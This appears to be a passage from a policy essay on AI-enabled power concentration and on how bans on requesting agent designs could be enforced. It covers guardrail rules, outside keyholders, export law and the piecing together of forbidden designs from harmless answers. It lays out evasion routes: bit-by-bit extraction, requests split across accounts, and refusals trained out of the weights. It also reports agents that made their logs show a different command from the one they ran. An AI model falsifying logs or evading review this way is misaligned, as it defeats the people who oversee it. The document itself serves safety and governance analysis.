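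Steckler also doubts that the armed forces would replace this equipment quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. But Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones suggests that a country at war can move much faster. Steckler is also considering an AI that seizes weapons against the army's will, whereas a president can order the army to buy autonomous weapons and may need only enough to replace the units that would refuse.

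### What other people still control

A holder with agents still depends on the people who maintain them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes overthrew them. The engineers could delay a warning by a few hours or change which threats the ruler sees, and the ruler wouldn't understand the system well enough to notice. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government offered tech workers draft deferments and subsidised their mortgages.

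An honest oracle would reduce this problem, because the ruler could ask it to review the engineers' work, but the engineers might control what the oracle receives. A small group is also easier to reward. Paying 100,000 officials $100,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, while 200 engineers could each get $5 million for a tenth of that. The ruler would probably find it easier to keep 200 people loyal than 100,000, but a single defection could do far more damage.

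Many governments would also depend on foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A holder who owns an oracle and enough chips to run the resulting agents would be safe from such a shutdown. Suppliers could still refuse to sell the holder more chips, which would limit the number of agents but not stop those already running.

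*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary lead might get around such limits by buying land, power-generation sites and semiconductor materials before others realise how valuable they will become. This doesn't require agents, because an oracle could identify what to buy. However, legal ownership of a power plant is little help if police the owner doesn't control can enter it.

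A company is especially exposed to this because its computers are on territory that a government controls. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures come largely from gut estimates, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives reason to doubt how much governments would see. The difference between the figures is still informative because both assume obedient AI. A president already has an army and a police force, which a company would have to acquire or defeat.

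Rivals may have similar systems. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. If AI sped up AI research enormously, the same few months could become a huge lead. For example, a company three months ahead is about 19% more capable if capability by some measure doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that company. A reader replied that governments were more likely to take over the companies, which would move the danger to the executive branch.

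*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that citizens could also use AI to organise and to expose corruption. This helps while the government still needs their cooperation, but evidence of a crime matters less to a ruler whom no court, voter or soldier can remove.

A holder who can't trust the agents gains less from having them. The obvious precaution is to keep staff who can shut the agents down, but those staff could also stop an obedient agent from carrying out an illegal order. So stronger protection against the agents makes the holder more dependent on the staff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that a cyberattack could give an enemy control of an automated army as well as disable it. A human army doesn't have this weakness.

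### How much of the limit survives

With obedient software agents, the restriction no longer does much to limit the holder's power in computer research or cyber operations. It still limits administration somewhat, because field staff can refuse. Most of the human check on physical force remains until the holder has autonomous weapons and a way to maintain them. A company's leaders would therefore remain fairly dependent on other people even with software agents. A head of government would depend less on other people, particularly one who already had a loyal minority in the police or army and needed agents only to replace uncooperative officials.

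If the agents obey, people remain in control of AI, but everyone except the holder may lose the ability to object. Proof that an agent always does what its owner wants would ease concerns about the AI's own power, but it would be alarming if the owner were a president who refused to leave office.

The judgement for heads of government would change if armies bought large numbers of weapons that need no crew, or if one official could change the instructions of every agent in a ministry. It would change in the other direction if several institutions had to approve such changes and the agents reliably refused illegal orders. Governments could test some of this by having ministry staff refuse a mock illegal order while inspectors measure how much of it the agents complete anyway. The inspectors would then have the engineers try to stop the agents. If the agents finished 90% of the work and only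 the minister could stop them, the staff could no longer protect anyone by refusing.

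## How a ban on asking for agent designs could be defined and enforced

A ban could stop the holder from asking for an agent, but it would have to define which designs it covers and give someone other than the holder the power to refuse such requests.

### Where to draw the line

A ban could apply to questions on a certain subject, to designs for systems with certain properties, to answers likely to cause harm, or to what people build and run afterwards. The table shows how each version would apply to the same five requests.

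| Request | Ban on the subject of autonomous systems | Ban on systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable | Ban on answers with high predicted harm | Licence to build or run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat program | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Not needed |
| Trading bot | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless it could disrupt markets | Financial regulators already supervise these |
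| General research agent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on who will use it | Needed, but easy to evade |
| Automated factory | Forbidden | Unclear | Depends on what it makes | Needed, and hard to evade |
| Better training algorithm | Allowed | Allowed | Hard to predict | Needed only for large training runs |

A ban by subject is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer only has to read the question. But it would forbid many harmless programs, since even a thermostat acts toward a goal without human approval. It would also miss a request for a training algorithm, which looks like a question about statistics but could make every later agent more capable.

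A ban based on an agent's properties handles the thermostat better. Bengio and colleagues (2025) accept that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe to operate if their limited abilities make a loss of control unlikely enough. They also suggest limiting how far ahead an agent can plan. A regulator could forbid only agents that meet all three of these conditions: they act for more than a day without approval, work in several unrelated fields, and complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. A holder could still ask for an agent that manages 39-hour tasks and improve it later. A program that only breaks into computers would count as narrow, however dangerous it was. It is unclear whether the factory would count as narrow, because a bottle plant would, but a plant that makes machine tools can help to make almost anything.

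Another approach allows any question but regulates what people do with the answers. European Union financial rules already require a firm that trades by algorithm to test its programs and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Licences would suit factories, which are hard to hide, but a research agent that needs only a scaffold can run on ordinary computers. Licences for large training runs also become less effective as algorithms improve. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. With an algorithm ten times as efficient, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold.

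The best ban would probably combine these tests. Enforcers would use a design's properties to decide which requests need attention, so that they could skip simple devices such as thermostats. They would then refuse requests based on predicted harm, and require licences for factories and large training runs. Byrnes's rule that an AI may only output pixels avoids all these judgements, but it limits only what the oracle does, so the holder could still ask for an agent design.

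### The guardrail rule

Bengio and colleagues give an exact rule for judging answers by predicted harm in their 2026 paper. People first define a harmful event. The predictor then estimates the chance of that event if the system releases the answer, p₁, and if it abstains, p₀. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and the rule compares their logarithms:

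increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

The system withholds any answer that raises the odds of harm by at least a threshold, α. If α = 0.1, that means an increase of about a tenth or more.

One harmful event they suggest is a single actor gaining economic, computing or political resources beyond a set limit. The actor can be a third party, so in principle the rule could count the holder's own rise to power as a harm. Suppose the chance of this is 2% if the oracle abstains. With some invented predictions, the rule gives these results:

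| Request | Chance of harm after release | Increase in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat program | 2% | 0 | Release |
| Better training algorithm | 2.1% | 0.05 | Release |
| General research agent | 3% | 0.42 | Withhold |

Because the rule works with odds, it is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.02% increases the log odds by 0.69, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 51% increases the log odds by 0.04, so the system releases it, although it adds a hundred times as much risk. People who already expect a catastrophe might want a different rule.

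Small increases also add up. Twenty improvements like the training algorithm would each pass, but together they would raise the chance of harm from 2% to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total increase from everything the system releases, and suggest dividing it among the answers. With a total limit of 0.5, the system could release at most ten such algorithms.

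An agent design is a hard case because the harm is distant and depends on what several people do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the holder builds the research agent, a 50% chance that it works, a 10% chance that the holder then misuses it or loses control, and a 40% chance that nobody stops the resulting harm. Multiplying these gives 0.6%, which raises the total risk from 2% to 2.6%. The log-odds rise by 0.27, so the system withholds the design. If each of the four estimates were half as large, the log-odds would rise by about 0.02 and the system would release the design. If each were twice as large, the design would add 9.6 percentage points of risk. A pathogen recipe involves fewer steps between the answer and the harm, so errors in the estimates compound less.

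The result also depends on what happens if the oracle abstains. Suppose the holder has a 90% chance of getting an equally good design elsewhere. The chance of harm is then 2.54% if the oracle abstains and 2.6% if it releases the design. The oracle releases it because abstaining would hardly help. Two companies' oracles could each release a dangerous design because the other probably would. A regulator could prevent this by telling both to assume that no other source exists.

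Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false for a hospital that needs a defensive agent during an attack. They say such cases need a separate analysis. A holder who wants an agent can also raise α, redefine the harm or remove the guardrail.

### Refusal, review and a public vote

Most chat assistants refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the model has to infer whether a request is legitimate from the request itself. The user writes the request, so an army can say that its agent is for a hospital. Anyone with the model's parameters can also train the refusals away, so trained refusal is some protection against customers and rogue employees but almost none against the model's holder.

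Human reviewers can ask for proof, but they are slow. An oracle that receives 10,000 questions a day would need about 100 reviewers if each question took five minutes. They would also have to read the answers, because an innocent question about power cuts could produce a plan to run the oracle as an agent. A guardrail could send reviewers only the riskiest 2%, which three people could handle, provided it rarely missed a dangerous request.

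A proposal from 2012 would take the decision away from the holder. The holder would publish every question in advance and put it to a vote, and the oracle would answer only if nine-tenths approved. In an assembly of 500, any 51 members could block a question. The rule would be very effective against a scaffold, because at one vote a day, a task of 5,000 steps would take almost 14 years.

Voting on every question would also slow down cancer research, which might need thousands of follow-up questions. Publishing the questions could reveal which weakness a hospital had found in its network. Voters would judge each question without seeing the answer, and publishing the answer first would defeat the purpose if it were a weapon design. Voting makes more sense for a few momentous requests, such as the design of a successor or a national defence agent, with ordinary review for everything else.

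### Someone who can refuse the holder

All of these methods fail if the holder can overrule them. A president who controls the oracle, for example, can dismiss the reviewers, cancel the vote and switch off the guardrail. A ban that binds the holder therefore needs an outside party that can see what the holder asks and physically stop the oracle from answering.

Seeing the questions is the easier part. *AI Safety* proposes a monitor that receives copies of an AI agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports separately to an independent party. The same arrangement could copy every question and answer from an oracle to its inspectors. Inspectors who relied on records kept by the oracle's holder could easily miss a deleted question. Records from AI systems can be unreliable too. The paper reports that during tests in 2026, some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make their activity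 logs show one command when they had run another.

Inspectors could refuse an answer only if they held a key that the oracle needs to run. Suppose five institutions each hold a key and any four can approve a request. If each has an independent 20% chance of giving in to pressure for a forbidden design, the chance that the oracle's holder gets at least four keys is about 0.7%. If each independently approves a legitimate request 95% of the time, about 98% of legitimate requests go through. The chance of a forbidden request being approved would be closer to 20% if the president appointed all five keyholders, since they would probably give in together.

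The keys would also be useless if the holder had an unprotected copy of the oracle. The inspectors would have to guard its parameters, which would make them something like joint owners, and they would need to obey the ban too. A government could do this for a company, and a court, a legislature or a group of other countries might do it for a government. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development and use of advanced AI. This is easier to imagine for a company than for an army, because foreign inspectors would learn a great deal about the army's plans from its questions.

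An outside party with the power to refuse requests could abuse that power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that governments should be able to block an advanced model if independent assessors find its risks unacceptable. But he also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes. An inspector who could refuse hospitals' requests and approve the army's would be a new source of the danger the ban was supposed to reduce.

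### Secret designs and controlled exports

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from its creation, even if a private citizen works it out without government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". An equivalent law for agent designs would apply to an oracle's answer as soon as the oracle produced it, before any official had classified it.

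Courts have rarely tested the "born secret" rule. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. Nuclear weapons are also a much narrower subject than agents, and a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. If every working agent design were born secret, thousands of programmers would break the law by writing a page of code. A legislature could limit the law to designs for general agents far more capable than any in public use, but officials would need a way to recognise them.

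Export controls cover more subjects. American law restricts giving foreigners technical data about weapons, or technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these rules already apply to AI answers, because they depend on the information itself, not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about defence equipment. Every model gave information that was probably export-controlled in at least one category, though the researchers didn't build anything to check that the answers were accurate.

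The same article explains why companies can't simply follow the rules. An expert may need hours to decide whether the rules cover a piece of technical information, and the decision can depend on the reader's nationality and location, which users can fake. If each answer took three hours to review, an oracle that received 10,000 questions a day would need 3,750 reviewers. If it instead refused every question in the controlled fields, it couldn't help with much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing. Just Security recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser rules for the rest. The same approach would be sensible for agent designs.

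Enforcement depends on who counts as the exporter. The article says it is the company that develops and runs the model, since that company decides who gets access, and that the company may be liable even if a user tricked the model. A similar rule would give an oracle's holder a strong reason to stop customers from obtaining agents. It would not stop the holder from asking for an agent and building it within the country, because nothing would be exported.

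It is uncertain whether the rules apply even to foreign users. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the June 2026 order against Anthropic was lawful where it applied to foreign nationals within the United States. The regulations require a "release" of technology, such as source code, but a user who receives an answer never sees the model's code or parameters. Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory fits an oracle better, because the user wants the answer itself. It would cover an answer that explains how to build a missile, but probably not most designs for a general research agent, unless officials first put such agents on the control list.

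### The rules of 2025 and 2026

AI companies' policies focus on a few dangerous subjects. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added filters to its strongest model to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under its safety framework from the same year, OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up their own improvement. Neither company forbids customers from asking for an agent, and both sell tools for building agents.

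The EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Those risks can include loss of control, so a developer might have to consider what agents its oracle could design. But the Act doesn't ban asking for an agent design, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an army's oracle.

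The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and many organisations supported in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. One of its suggested limits is on AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. This would rule out a system that escapes its owners. But a holder who signs an order for a self-improving agent has given human authorisation, so governments would have to specify whose authorisation counts.

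In the United States, the government has gained considerable influence over which models companies release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government testing and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that the administration approved a broad launch in July. The article argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

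Officials finished the testing framework in August but haven't published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether companies may share their models with other governments. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether their models are under review.

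This system offers a precedent for outside refusal, since the government did take two models out of use. But it is designed to review models before release, so a company that kept an oracle for its own use might never trigger a review, and no known part of the framework restricts what the company could ask. The system would do even less to restrain the government, which decides what to approve. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Free speech law may require some of these safeguards anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do.

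### Models that anyone can download

Even a well-enforced ban on asking one oracle for agent designs does little if its holder can ask another. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Users can run these models on their own computers, where nobody else sees the questions, and can remove the guardrails. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

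Alternatives to a restricted model can appear quickly. The day after the United States imposed controls on Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download and run it, according to Lawfare. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published by the website Transformer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but banning one would clearly have left the ability available in the other. The article acknowledges that export controls can still gain time.

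The Japanese outlet Cloud Watch reported in August 2026 that open-weight models fall outside the American review. A careful company may therefore have to wait for approval while another publishes the weights of a similar model without review. One practical reason for the gap is that a government can't withdraw a file that people in many countries have already copied. It could still review a domestic developer's model before publication.

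How much an open model weakens a ban depends on what its holder wants designed. Today's open models can write a scaffold, so banning an oracle from writing one would achieve almost nothing. They can't yet design a superintelligent agent. If open models reach a given ability a year after the leading oracle, a ban on that oracle delays designs at that level by up to a year. Defenders could use the time to fix software or test safeguards. After that, a regulator who wants to stop conversion would have to control the chips that run the agent, the factories that build its machines, or the publication of the next open model.

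## Whether a forbidden design can be assembled from harmless answers

A reviewer who judges each question separately can refuse a request for an agent and still approve requests for its parts, because almost every part has an ordinary use. A hospital might want a program that puts tasks in order, a law firm one that keeps notes on earlier results, and a school one that tests its pupils' code. Someone who gets all three programs, plus a few lines of code to connect them, has most of an agent's scaffold.

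### Eighty thousand yes-or-no answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that people can break a complex answer into a series of yes-or-no questions. In an example from a LessWrong commenter, spenser n, a user who wants a program for taking over the world asks whether its first bit is 1, then repeats the question for every later bit.

A 10-kilobyte program holds 80,000 bits, so at most 80,000 yes-or-no answers specify it completely. At one answer a second, that takes about 22 hours. If each answer picks one of m possibilities, it carries log₂ m bits, and longer answers quickly reduce the number needed:

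| Form of answer | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 80,000 |
| A choice from 32 options | 5 | 16,000 |
| A line of 80 characters | 640 | 125 |
| A page of 2,000 characters | 16,000 | 5 |

Prior knowledge also reduces the number of questions needed. A user who can guess each bit of the program with 90% confidence lacks only about 0.47 bits of information per bit, so about 37,500 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough. A user who already has 1,000 candidate programs can identify the one that works with ten questions.

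The answers must also describe the same program. Many different programs might do what the user wants, and an oracle that starts afresh with every question could describe a different one each time. The user can prevent this by listing the bits so far and asking whether some working program begins with them and continues with a 1. But then the user has to state the program's purpose in every question, and a reviewer who read any one of the 80,000 would know it. Asking bit by bit therefore gets around a limit on the length of answers but doesn't hide the purpose. To hide the purpose, the user has to divide the design into parts that make sense by themselves.

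### What the user has to know

Dividing a design into harmless questions takes knowledge that a person who needs an oracle may not have. The user must know which parts the design needs, what each part does and how the parts connect, and must notice when one is wrong. Smaller parts look more harmless, but they leave the user with more of the design work because there are more connections to consider. If every part might affect every other, 10 parts have 45 possible connections and 50 parts have 1,225.

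The user could ask the oracle how to divide the design into parts, but asking which components an unsupervised research agent needs reveals the purpose as clearly as asking for the agent. The user might instead get a division from an open-weight model without any reviewer seeing the question. That works only if the model can roughly outline the design, which it may not be able to do if nobody has invented it yet.

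Assembly from harmless answers is most useful for designs whose outline is public but whose parts are difficult. An automated factory fits this description. A NASA team published an outline of one in 1982, and the oracle's holder could ask about bearings, furnaces and robot hands for years without mentioning a factory that copies itself. The method is less useful for agent scaffolds, which are easy to divide into parts but which anyone can already download. A new kind of superintelligent agent would be more valuable, but the holder may not know which parts to ask for, because only the oracle may know what they are.

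### Two designs from public sources

In 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public information. The National Security Archive (2025) describes this test, called the "Nth Country Experiment" after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden learned only after their final briefing at the laboratory that their bomb would probably have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima's.

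James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, put the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three could have succeeded. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s had not. An oracle could give its holder the same advantage by confirming that a design exists. A weapon would also have required nuclear material. The report estimated that facilities to make it would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff, and getting that material is still the main obstacle for a country that wants a bomb.

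The laboratory let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow could have told them they were on the right track. An oracle's refusals could reveal just as much. If a user asks about eight approaches and the oracle refuses to discuss only one, the user learns as much as from three yes-or-no answers. The oracle could hide the right approach by refusing to discuss all eight, but then honest researchers couldn't ask about the seven harmless ones.

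Howard Morland worked out the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb in six months by reading public sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing staff, though he had taken only five college courses in physics and chemistry. When *The Progressive* wanted to publish his article in 1979, the government argued that it could censor even public facts if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", they threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

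In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) stopped publication, but partly because he found ideas in the article that weren't public. He also emphasised the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren thought the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need advanced industry and good scientists, but that it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends.

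The people Morland interviewed may have accidentally revealed secrets to him. But Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, worked out a less accurate version without seeing the article. The case ended because a newspaper published Hansen's findings. By then the government's own court filings had revealed that Morland was substantially right, as scientists at another government laboratory complained to a senator.

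Both cases support the worry that people can assemble a dangerous design from pieces that nobody thought to protect. Much of the work was picking the few facts that mattered out of a huge literature. An oracle could make that much quicker, so three years is probably a poor guide to how long its holder would need. The oracle wouldn't make the factories or nuclear material easier to get.

### When a collection is secret and its parts are not

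American secrecy law addresses this problem by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none reveals separately. The rule appears in an executive order quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, and the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) kept it.

In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argues that classifying a collection of unclassified items is usually a mistake, because an adversary who can get the separate items can also put them together. He prefers what officials call the "keystone" principle, under which at least one part of a secret must be classified, however the secret is divided. Reviewers should judge each part as if its reader were an expert who already knew everything the government had released.

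This principle would make the job of an oracle's reviewers much simpler, because they could refuse one essential part and answer everything else. It works only if such a part exists and honest people rarely need it. A scaffold has no such part, because most programmers could write all of it. For a more capable agent, the essential part might be a new training method, but that could also be the part medical researchers most want.

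Counting the harmless answers doesn't give a clear limit either. Quist cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is secret. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 or 498 would be secret.

People can also divide a request among themselves. In a case that reached an appeals court in 1982, a reporter had asked the US Army for readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, and the trial court ordered the Army to release them all, noting that different people could ask for one unit each. The appeals court reversed that order, relying partly on the Army's sworn assurance that it would quickly detect any such attempt, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982). The courts never saw that assurance tested. The Army had also made each unit's ratings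 confidential, which was a more dependable safeguard.

Officials can use the same reasoning to withhold almost anything. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that insignificant facts can become significant together, but notes that people in legal disputes usually use this point as an argument, not just a description. In a 2005 study of American freedom of information law, David Pozen objected that agencies had applied the theory in ways nobody could disprove. An inspector who can refuse an oracle's answers could do the same, since almost any fact might help complete some forbidden design.

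### Reviewing everything a user has asked

Judging each question together with all the earlier answers is an obvious improvement on judging it alone. Suppose a forbidden design has ten parts, and anyone who gets all ten raises the chance of harm from 2% to 3%. A guardrail that sees only the request for the last part might estimate a 1% chance that the user has the other nine. Releasing the part then raises the predicted chance of harm to 2.01%, which increases the log-odds by 0.005. Under the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would release it. Ten such answers would use up only 0.05 of a total limit of 0.5. If the guardrail's input shows that the user has the other nine parts, the log-odds increase by 0.42 and it withholds the answer.

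The guardrail or outside inspectors can keep a record of past answers, so the oracle can still answer each question without remembering earlier ones. But they can't check every combination of answers, because a user with 10,000 answers has about 50 million pairs and more than 10^33 sets of ten. The guardrail would instead have to predict directly what the user could build from the answers so far.

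Whether harmless answers add up to a forbidden design also depends on what the user already knew, which the record may not show. In a 1982 case described by the U.S. Department of Justice, a court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of drugs it had supplied to Congress's doctor. The list named no patients, but it could have given someone who already knew a little about a politician's health the fact they lacked.

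Honest researchers would lose some privacy under this review, because a record of every question reveals unpublished ideas. Inspectors would need to keep that record for years, since a project as slow as Livermore's would look harmless in any single month. The review would also raise false alarms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is assembling a forbidden design, and the review catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest users. Among a million users, it would flag 90 who were assembling a forbidden design and about 10,000 who were not.

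Questions from the oracle's holder are harder to review than questions from a customer. If the holder is a national laboratory with 5,000 scientists, they will eventually ask about the parts of nearly everything. A guardrail that treats the whole laboratory as one user will refuse more and more ordinary questions, but if it treats each scientist separately, the director can spread a forbidden project among 50 of them. Reviewers could group questions by project, but the laboratory decides what counts as a project.

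### Limits, linked accounts and inspections

Limiting the number of answers works well against a scaffold, which may need thousands of them, but badly against a design. A limit of 100 pages a month would still allow twenty 10-kilobyte programs. To block even one, the limit would have to be under five pages in total, which would make the oracle nearly useless to a cancer researcher. A looser limit can still cause delay. At 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day, the program that took 22 hours would take 80 days.

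A group can also get around a per-account limit by using several accounts. Twenty accounts give it twenty times as many answers, and it can divide its questions so that no account's history contains more than a twentieth of them. Linking accounts used by the same group would prevent this, but users would have to prove who they are, and a team of honest colleagues would look much like a conspiracy. If two companies each had an oracle, they would have to compare records to find questions split between them, and each might learn what the other's customers were working on.

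The remaining defence is to let people ask what they like and inspect what they build. This burdens researchers the least, since only those who build something need a licence, though a hospital that urgently needs a defensive agent might lose weeks. Inspection also doesn't depend on knowing how the builder got the design. But inspectors would still miss most scaffolds, so somebody would also have to restrict automated querying of the oracle.

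### A trial with a harmless secret

Researchers could test whole-history review safely by declaring a harmless design forbidden, such as a loom that weaves one complicated pattern. Textile engineers would know the loom's outline, but some parts would be hard to get right. A 2019 court opinion by Judge Williams mentions a loosely similar test, "Operation Mosaic", in which the FBI looked at seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act.

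Teams of novices, engineers and loom designers would try to get the design from a text-only model. Reviewers would see some teams' questions one at a time and other teams' whole history. Some teams would have several unlinked accounts. A comparison group would use only published sources, as the Livermore physicists did. Engineers with honest projects would ask the same model about ordinary looms, and the reviewers wouldn't know which users were after the forbidden design. The trial should last for months, because teams that take their time are harder to catch.

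If the review works, teams subject to it should do no better than teams with only published sources, and the honest engineers should still get nearly all their answers. If none of 60 teams succeeded, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 20 such teams would succeed. They should also examine the unfinished designs, because a team with nine of the ten parts may be only a week from success.

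The questions asked by any team that succeeded would be the most useful result. Reviewers could learn to recognise such questions if they differed from the honest engineers' questions. If nobody could tell the two sets apart, even afterwards, reviewing questions couldn't stop that kind of assembly, and the loom would have to be caught when somebody built it.
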